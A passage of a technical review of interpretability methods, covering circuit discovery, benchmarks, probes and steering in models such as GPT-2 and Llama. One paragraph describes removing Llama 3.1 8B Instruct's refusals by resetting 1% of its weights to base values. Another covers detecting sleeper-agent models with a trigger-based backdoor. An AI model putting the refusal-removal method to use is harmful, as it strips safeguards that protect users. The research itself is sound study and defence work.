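Here $s$ is the component's score, $h$ is what it computes in the partly altered run, and $h'$ is its activation on the other prompt. The constant $c_k$ is the same for all components and makes the values of $\alpha$ add up to $k$. For four components with scores 2, 1, −1 and −2 and $k=2$, the constant is 0, and the model keeps 88%, 73%, 27% and 12% of their activations. If the output moves away from the original answer, training adjusts the scores. Because $k$ varies, one training run produces a ranking that works for both small and large groups of components.

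This helps when heads back each other up. If either of two heads is enough, removing them one at a time gives both an effect of 0. With a small $k$, the training sometimes suppresses most of both, so it can learn that keeping one of them matters. Arora and colleagues prove that after a single step of the simplest training procedure, the scores on average match a form of integrated gradients, shifted to have a mean of zero. The remaining steps can improve on that estimate.

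On a public benchmark for locating components, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next-best entry. The benchmark measures how much of the model's logit difference remains when only the highest-ranked components keep their activations. The size of the lead needs careful interpretation, because the score would be about 1 if every group of selected components reproduced the full model's logit difference exactly. A score of 5.6 means that the selected components favour the correct answer much more strongly than the whole model does, presumably because the ranking leaves out components that oppose it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit. They report that their method also does well on a second measure they added, which tests only whether the selected components still favour the correct answer.

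They also applied the method to weights, to find which changes during fine-tuning caused a behaviour. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which refuses some requests, with the base model it was trained from. They used a judge's ratings of refusals as the training signal to select 1% of the weights, then reset these to their values in the base model. This removed the refusals while maintaining the model's capabilities. Like denoising, the experiment shows that resetting these weights is sufficient to restore the earlier behaviour, but resetting a different 1% might work as well.

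## How do components combine to carry out a task?

To understand how important heads work together, we need to know which other heads or neurons use each head's output, and what they do with it. A ranking of heads doesn't show this, so researchers draw the model as a graph. The nodes are components, and the edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. A circuit is a part of this graph that carries out a particular task.

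### Three tests for a circuit

To run a circuit by itself, we knock out everything outside it, for example by replacing those activations with averages. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed three tests for a circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference between the right and the wrong answer when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ the same for the full model. $C\setminus K$ is the circuit with a set of its components $K$ also knocked out.

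- Faithfulness requires $|F(M)-F(C)|$ to be small, so that the circuit does about as well as the model.
- Completeness requires $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ to be small for every set $K$ in the circuit, so that the two remain alike when we damage them in the same way.
- Minimality requires that for every component $v$ in the circuit, there is some $K$ for which $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ is large, so that no component is superfluous.

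Suppose a model has two parallel routes, each enough to produce a logit difference of 4. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if we knock out that route in both the circuit and the model, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 4, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both routes is complete. It is also minimal, because although knocking out one route alone has no effect, knocking it out once the other is gone lowers the score from 4 to 0.

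Completeness is the hardest of these to test, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

### Induction: continuing a repeated pattern

One of the simplest circuits in language models needs only two heads. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a good guess for the next word is "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" earlier. In general, the circuit completes "A B … A" with B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works.

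A head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. If the text contains "cat sat", the residual stream at "sat" then also encodes that the previous token was "cat". When "cat" appears again, an induction head in a later layer computes a query there that matches this information. The head therefore attends to "sat", and its output-value matrix raises the logit of "sat".

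We can see the match in the attention equation. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the two embeddings and $W_{\text{prev}}$ the output-value matrix of the earlier head. Leaving aside positions and normalisation, the stream at B is $e_B + e_AW_{\text{prev}}$, so the induction head's score for B before scaling is

$$e_AW_{QK}(e_B+e_AW_{\text{prev}})^\top = e_AW_{QK}e_B^\top + e_AW_{QK}W_{\text{prev}}^\top e_A^\top$$

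The last term compares the current token with the token before B, and can be large whenever they match. A one-layer model has only the other term, which compares the current token with B itself. This explains why induction heads occur in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

The rule works for any tokens A and B, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise the logit of the token it attends to.

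"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads, including ones that match similar rather than identical tokens, account for most in-context learning. Here, in-context learning means that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than early ones, measured by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. The researchers studied 34 models during training and found that in-context learning improved sharply in the same early period in which induction heads formed. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the improvement occurred. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and the researchers rated its strength as "medium".

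*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests somewhat larger models by setting all their induction heads to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance on synthetic token sequences, while a model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Induction heads are therefore necessary for this task, but the task depends on repeated patterns, so the result is weaker evidence about in-context learning in general.

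In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) study how the circuit arises during training. They prove that, in a simplified Transformer and task, the weights move within a subspace of only 19 dimensions. In their experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head, and the time it took to emerge grew with the square of the context length.

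### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues studied the names task from the patching experiments, with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is also called indirect object identification, because the missing word, "Mary", is the indirect object. One way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and give the other. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. However, accuracy depends on the prompts and the scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured 79.7% on its own prompts.

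The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | record that "John" came before |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | attend to "went" and signal where the first "John" is |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | last token | steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
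| Name mover | 3 | last token | attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name mover | 2 | last token | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | last token | help copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by path patching backwards from the logits. The three name movers directly raise the logit of "Mary" relative to that of "John", and attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed representations of single names through each head's output-value matrix and the unembedding. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. One of the three, head 0 of layer 10, also raised the logits of capital cities in the experiments by Lv and colleagues. The same head can therefore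 take part in different tasks.

The S-inhibition heads came next because they affect the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The four heads convey both which name is repeated and where it first occurred. By patching in outputs from sentences that reversed one or both of these signals, the researchers found that

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

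Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. The value of $t$ is defined the same way for the name signal, but is 0 if the name is unrelated. The formula gives −3.30 when both signals are reversed. The measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John". Patching these heads with a different position caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position caused less than 8% of that drop. By their usual rule, the induction heads would predict "went", but later heads unexpectedly use their output as a pointer to the first "John".

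The researchers found the backup heads by accident, when they knocked out all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspected that training with dropout had caused this redundancy, but later results from McGrath and colleagues are evidence against that explanation.

The circuit's logit difference is within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit is 87% faithful. Every head passed the minimality test, although some accounted for as little as 1% of the original logit difference. The circuit did less well on completeness. It stayed similar to the model when Wang and colleagues knocked out random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from both. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

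Faithfulness alone is a weak test. A smaller circuit without backup or negative heads had a faithfulness error of only 0.1, yet it diverged from the model on random sets. The researchers also obtained the 87% figure with all feed-forward blocks left intact. Knocking out every feed-forward block after the first made the model unable to do the task.

The explanation did make a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting repetition, a second mention of "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model ranked "John" above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that one could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

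### Finding circuits automatically

Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) automates the repetitive part of this work. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), it starts at the output and works back towards the input. It patches each edge and measures how much the output changes, usually by KL divergence. If the change is below a threshold, it permanently removes the edge before testing the next one.

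According to the overview, ACDC rediscovered complete circuits, including the one for names. The paper that introduced the method, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), claims only that ACDC recovered most of a circuit already known from manual work. ACDC produces a graph without explanations, so someone still has to find out what each head does.

GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, so testing them one by one is slow. Edge attribution patching scores all edges at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Other methods learn a mask over the edges by gradient descent.

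These approaches treat redundancy differently. Suppose either of two edges is enough to produce the right answer. ACDC removes the first edge it tests, because the second still works, and then keeps the second, so which edge ends up in the circuit depends on the testing order. A method that scores each edge in the intact model may give both edges scores near 0 and discard them both.

### A common benchmark

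Researchers used to test such methods on different tasks with different measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to make results comparable. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and a model trained to contain a known circuit. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and grade-school science questions. The benchmark pairs each model only with tasks that the model performs reasonably well.

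One track tests how well methods locate circuits. It defines faithfulness as the share of the model's logit difference $m$ that a circuit recovers, relative to a model with every component ablated ($\varnothing$). It then combines the results for circuits $C_k$ that contain different shares $k$ of the edges:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\quad \mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\quad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

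The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds components that help with the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how closely the circuits match the full model's behavior, including the effects of components that hurt task performance, and 0 is best. If circuits of every size had a faithfulness of 2, the CPR would be 2 and the CMD would be 1.

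The table shows some of the distances. Each method replaced activations with those from a matched prompt that changes the relevant information.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Llama, names | Llama, easy science | Llama, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
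| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average for both measures. Exact patching did surprisingly poorly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. The replacement activations also mattered, since attribution patching's distance on GPT-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.29 when it used average activations instead of activations from matched prompts.

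The second track is about where a model represents a particular variable in an algorithm. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If we take the representation of the carry from 30 + 47, which needs none, and patch it into the first sum, the answer should change from 42 to 32. This track also includes a task about the countries, continents and languages of cities. For most tasks, the score is the percentage of such patches that give the predicted answer.

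Methods differ in how they choose what to patch in a vector. Distributed alignment search learns directions for the variable being studied. Other methods select from units found without knowledge of the task, such as principal components or the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to rebuild a vector from a few active features. The simplest methods select from the vector's raw dimensions or patch the whole vector. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

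| Method | Answer's position, multiple choice | Answer's position, science | Carried one | City's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77 | 74 | 54 | 58 |
| Raw dimensions | 66 | 69 | 47 | 53 |
| Principal components | 53 | 72 | 37 | 48 |
| SAE features | 58 | 55 | 38 | 50 |
| Full vector | 46 | 47 | 35 | 47 |

SAE features did no better than raw dimensions, and here they did worse in every column. This is disappointing for a method meant to find more meaningful units, but the result covers only publicly available SAEs and variables the researchers chose in advance. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it trains directly on the score. Even so, the evidence for a carried one was weak in Llama and at chance level in Gemma, so these models may not add numbers by carrying.

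A competition later in 2025 produced some improvements, but no method was best on both measures. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging the edge scores of four methods raised the CPR for GPT-2 on names to 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact patching. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. This raised Llama's CPR on the same task from 2.08 to 2.39, but the distance on multiple choice was 0.45, far worse than the best baseline's 0.09.

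In the track for variables, adding non-linear functions to distributed alignment search raised the score for locating a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70, but didn't help locate the carried 1 in addition. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible functions can find variables the model doesn't contain, so these gains need further checks.

### When several circuits pass the same tests

Even if a circuit scores highly, other circuits might score just as well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on Boolean functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. In every case, several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour. A single circuit could also have several interpretations, and a single algorithm could match different subspaces of the same network.

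In larger models, researchers can't list all candidates, but they can search for alternatives. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this mainly in GPT-2 small. They looked for circuits that work even when every other edge is set to zero, which they call sheaves. Their search learns a number $l_e$ for each edge $e$, and the sigmoid $\sigma(l_e)$ measures how strongly it favours keeping that edge. After finding one circuit with edges $R$, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing them:

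$$\mathcal L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the whole graph. On the names task, this gave two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both were 100% accurate, but they had only 96 edges in common, or 4.1% of their combined total. On the other benchmark tasks, pairs of circuits shared between 5.1% and 11.0% of their edges, with accuracies from 91.3% to 100%. In 20 searches on the names task, the circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

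Existing methods were unstable too. ACDC found different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The circuits all shared 174 of 608 edges when removed edges carried activations from another prompt, and 302 of 6,951 when removed edges carried zero. Edge attribution patching found a different circuit when only the names in the prompts changed.

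Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. If three edges contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the right answer's lead, the first alone contributes as much as the other two together. With thousands of edges, a vast number of subsets have nearly the same sum, and any of them gives the right answer if the lead is large enough.

These results show that we can't assume the circuit a search finds is the model's only mechanism. They are weaker evidence that the circuits have nothing important in common. The 96 shared edges are about twice the 46 expected from two random selections of the same sizes. The 11 edges common to 20 circuits are also far more than chance would produce, and those 11 alone achieved over 90% accuracy.

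Three of the edges were enough for 86.7%. They connect the input to the first feed-forward block, that block to head 7 of layer 10, and that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of names. Without input to its queries and keys, the head probably attends to all tokens equally and so suppresses "John" more than "Mary", because "John" occurs twice. If so, the three edges solve the task, but the head behaves differently than it does in an ordinary run.

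Chen and colleagues argue that no single edge is indispensable, since removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When they prohibited all three, their search no longer found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. It succeeded only after they split the sentences by the order of the names. Within each group, the right answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit could succeed without detecting the repetition.

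How researchers remove the rest of the model also determines what they are testing. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method strongly affect faithfulness scores. If researchers replace the removed components' activations with their averages, a circuit that predicts names may still receive the information that a name belongs in the blank. If they use zeros instead, the circuit must supply that information itself or do without it. Miller and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state precisely what they claim about a circuit.

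Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as causally relevant but as only one of many ways the model can carry out the task, and they don't reject circuit discovery. A stricter completeness test would help establish whether the model uses all these circuits at once. Chen and colleagues checked that accuracy falls to about chance level when only the edges outside a circuit remain. The stricter test by Wang and colleagues also damages the circuit and the full model in the same way and compares them again. A circuit that omits a working parallel route should fail that test, even if it gets every answer right by itself.

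## What can a trained classifier read from a representation?

A circuit shows which components pass vectors to each other, but not what those vectors encode. To find out, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes a representation as input and predicts a property of the text that they chose in advance. One example is sentiment, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of finding sentiment and tested whether models use it.

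### From activations to a test score

Tigges and colleagues made short reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it." Each review had two positive or two negative words, drawn from 85 adjectives and 8 verbs. To train a probe on such reviews, we run the model on each one and save the residual-stream vector $h$ at the adjective after one chosen layer. The label $y$ is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. A linear probe then computes

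$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ but not the language model's weights. The loss for one example is $-\ln p$ if the review is positive and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is negative. If $w\cdot h+b$ is 2, then $p$ is 0.88, so the loss is 0.13 for a positive review and 2.13 for a negative one.

The test has to use adjectives that were not in the training data. A vector in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a probe trained on a few dozen words can fit almost any labelling of them. Besides accuracy, researchers often report the AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

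Repeating the procedure at every layer shows where the property is easiest to read. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and found that ordinary probes on Gemma 2 9B did best at layer 20, about halfway through the model. The same probe direction can also show how a representation changes between layers. In "Don't doubt it", the negative word "doubt" is part of a reassuring phrase. Tigges and colleagues compared layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 small on 27 examples with negation. In every example, the negated word's sentiment along the probe's direction had changed sign by layer 10, so the later vector reflects the phrase and not just the word.

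### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe that predicts parts of speech could succeed without reading any grammar from the representation. It could recognise the word "walk" from its vector and memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. To measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag and label each occurrence of the word with it. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds its control for part-of-speech tagging in the same way. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

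$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

If one probe scores 97% on the real tags and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity is 7 points. A simpler probe that scores 96% and 60% has a selectivity of 36 points, and its result is better evidence about the representation.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes predicted parts of speech about as accurately as probes with hidden layers, and were more selective. They also compared the layers of ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks. Probes on the second layer were about as accurate as probes on a random representation, which on its own would suggest that training had added nothing, but their selectivity was much higher.

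Critics have questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy for the control is pure memorisation, which makes it quite unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy drops substantially when the representations come from a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore depends both on the probe's capacity to memorise and on how easily a representation reveals which word it came from.

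A good control should leave a probe's likely shortcut available. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to distinguish successful from failed hidden states. States at some positions succeed more often than others, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. To account for this, the control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels in synthetic tasks. In a task that required tracking whether a count was odd or even, the control probes' accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

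Voita and Titov proposed another approach in 2020, based on description length. As Barez and colleagues explain it, the measure takes into account both a probe's accuracy and the complexity it needs. Suppose we have to send someone the labels, and both of us already have the representations. We send the first labels without any help, train a probe on them, use it to encode the next ones, and keep retraining as we go. The total cost in bits is

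$$L = -\sum_i \log_2 p_i(y_i\mid h_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability from a probe trained only on earlier labels. With two equally likely classes, an unaided label costs 1 bit, while a label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.95 costs 0.074 bits. If a probe reaches that level after 100 of 1,000 labels, the total is about 167 bits. If it needs 500 labels, the total is about 537 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first representation makes the property much easier to extract.

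### Has it found a correlated property?

A sentiment probe with high selectivity may still be reading tone if all the positive training reviews are enthusiastic and all the negative ones are formal. Held-out reviews from the same source won't reveal this, so researchers also test on data where such a correlation may no longer hold. Kantamneni and colleagues used eight such datasets, some translated into another language and others with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

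Researchers can also construct the data so that the other property varies independently. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) took 221 events and had GPT-4o describe each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. They subtracted the vector for each negative text from the vector for its positive counterpart, then averaged the differences to get a shared sentiment direction. On new events, the average differences for tone and audience were closely aligned with this direction, with cosines between 0.953 and 0.975 in Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

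Individual pairs fit this direction much less well. It accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical difference. Much of the rest may reflect wording rather than sentiment, but part of it depended systematically on tone. After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify a pair's tone more often than with shuffled labels. A probe trained on reviews in a single tone might therefore learn a direction that is partly specific to that tone.

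### Three ways to find the direction

The weights $w$ of a linear probe define a direction in the representation space. Two simpler methods don't require training a classifier. The difference in means subtracts the average vector for negative reviews from the average for positive ones:

$$v = \operatorname{mean}(h\mid \text{positive}) - \operatorname{mean}(h\mid \text{negative})$$

The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors vary most, and finding it takes no labels at all.

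A two-dimensional example shows how these methods can give different results. Let sentiment $s$ and formality $f$ each be 1 or −1, and let the representation be $h = (s+f,\ f)$. Positive reviews have the vectors $(2,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and negative ones have $(0,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$.

| Method | Direction | Scores of positive reviews | Scores of negative reviews | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | (1, −1) | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 1 |
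| Difference in means, length 1 | (1, 0) | 2, 0 | 0, −2 | 0.875 |
| First principal component | (0.85, 0.53) | 2.23, −0.53 | 0.53, −2.23 | 0.75 |

The probe separates the reviews perfectly because it subtracts the second coordinate, which cancels out formality. The second coordinate contains no information about sentiment, so the difference in means gives it no weight and points in the direction the vector changes when only sentiment changes. The principal component mixes sentiment with formality because both contribute to the variation.

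The methods agreed better in the experiments by Tigges and colleagues. The table compares the methods' directions with the probe's in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Accuracy is the share of extreme-scoring tokens from web text for which the direction matched GPT-4's judgement of sentiment. The last two columns give the percentage of Pythia-1.4B's predictions that flipped when the researchers took a positive and a negative text and exchanged only their components along the direction.

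| Method | Cosine with probe | Accuracy on tokens | Flipped, template reviews | Flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 1 | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.991 | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| First principal component | 0.902 | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.871 | 86% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random direction | 0.005 | not reported | 0% | 0.6% |

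The probe's direction and the difference in means were almost parallel, perhaps because reviews from one template differ in little besides sentiment. Every direction came from template reviews and had much less effect on real reviews. Distributed alignment search did best, but Tigges and colleagues point out that it trains directly on the change in output and can overfit. Each patching figure is the best result across all layers, so every method looks somewhat better than it would at a layer fixed in advance.

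### Removing the direction

To test whether the model uses what a probe finds, we can remove the component of $h$ along the probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. With $u = w/\|w\|$, the new vector is

$$\tilde h = h - (h\cdot u)\,u$$

This is a simple form of concept erasure. Amnesic probing (Elazar et al., 2021) erases a concept and then measures how much worse the model gets at some task.

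A single projection may leave some information behind. Removing the probe's direction in the two-dimensional example gives $(1.5,1.5)$ and $(-0.5,-0.5)$ for the positive reviews, and $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(-1.5,-1.5)$ for the negative ones. The old probe now gives every review the same score, but a new one can still classify three of the four correctly. *Refit the Probe* argues that ablating a single direction does not test necessity. Iterative nullspace projection, which amnesic probing uses, repeatedly trains a new probe and removes its direction too. In the example, a second round reduces every vector to $(0,0)$, erasing formality along with sentiment. Removing the difference-in-means direction instead leaves both classes with the vectors $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which contain formality but no sentiment.

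Tigges and colleagues took real reviews that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly and removed sentiment directions at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment directions only at commas lowered accuracy by 18%. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model seems to collect information about the preceding phrase there and use it later. However, these directions came from distributed alignment search, so the experiment doesn't show that removing an ordinary probe's direction would lower accuracy as much.

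### Adding the direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the representation while the model runs:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

Tigges and colleagues gave a model a very positive film review and subtracted growing multiples of the sentiment direction in the first layer. The model's continuations became steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent. As with patching along a direction, this steering may work through a path the model doesn't normally use. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may also affect several features at once.

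In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering on the same 500 concepts. They trained most methods on 144 short texts per concept and applied them to two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Detection meant distinguishing texts with the concept from texts without it, some of which used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the model had to work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0.

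| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not applicable | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
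| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Linear probes were among the best detectors but nearly the worst at steering. The two-dimensional example suggests one reason. Adding the difference in means, $(2,0)$, turns the formal negative review $(0,1)$ into $(2,1)$, the vector of a formal positive review. Adding the probe's direction instead gives $(1,0)$, which no review produces. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore be poor at steering the model towards it. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, trains one direction for both tasks. It steered much better than the other directions but fell well short of prompting.

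The detection results are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's representations, reached 0.914. A language model wrote the positive texts, so many of them probably contained obvious keywords. The ranking of the better detectors is therefore weak evidence of how well they detect abstract properties. The steering scores have a clearer practical meaning, which is that asking a model to talk about a subject works better than adding any of these directions.

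### Where simple probes win

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did poorly in AxBench, partly because of how researchers selected and labelled them. AxBench took its concepts from automatically generated descriptions of the features, which are often shallow or wrong. Using labelled texts to choose features improved detection but not steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got better steering from SAE features in Gemma 2 9B. They compared when each feature was active with the tags, such as "baseball", that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had given their posts. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum that also passed a test of the feature's effect on the output, and tuned the steering strength separately for each. On several forums, these features steered about as well as the LoRA baseline from AxBench, but overall they steered less well than prompting.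 As they acknowledge, this is only a partial rebuttal. They tested concepts for which they had already found a well-matching feature, whereas AxBench fixes the concept first and then measures how well a method can steer towards it.

For classification, Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs more fairly by training probes on their features. Each probe used the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between the two classes. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, then repeated the selection with SAE probes as an added option. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC, even though they did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks.

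Kantamneni and colleagues found no average benefit from SAE probes when they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 or the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes also did not beat logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were wrong, although one might expect meaningful features to help most when the training data are poor. On the eight shifted datasets, SAE probes often generalised worse, partly because they relied on irrelevant features. For example, a probe for the phrase "living room" included a feature for materials used in scientific experiments. On two of three tasks the researchers examined, using only the most relevant feature instead of eight raised the AUC, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the third task needed all eight.

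A simple direction can detect a behaviour well even when its training examples look nothing like that behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models trained to behave badly when a trigger appeared, such as the year 2024 in the prompt. The detector was the difference between the model's mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. It recognised the triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, without any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues think this worked because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have separated triggered from untriggered prompts. Bad behaviour that changed the activations less could be much harder to detect.

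All these probes require someone to decide what to look for, and most need labelled examples of it. SAEs produce a large set of candidate features without labels, so they can be useful when nobody knows in advance which property matters.

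## In what units does a model store information?

A linear probe assumes that a property corresponds to a direction in the space of representations. Such probes succeed so often that many researchers take directions to be the units in which models store information. This is the linear representation hypothesis. As Barez and colleagues state it, a concept has a direction $v$ such that the dot product $h\cdot v$ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present in a representation $h$, and adding a multiple of $v$ to $h$ changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The strong form claims this for every concept, so that each representation is approximately a weighted sum of directions:

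$$h \approx \sum_j a_j v_j$$

The weak form claims it only for some concepts. Accurate probes and successful steering support the weak form, but the strong form has known exceptions.

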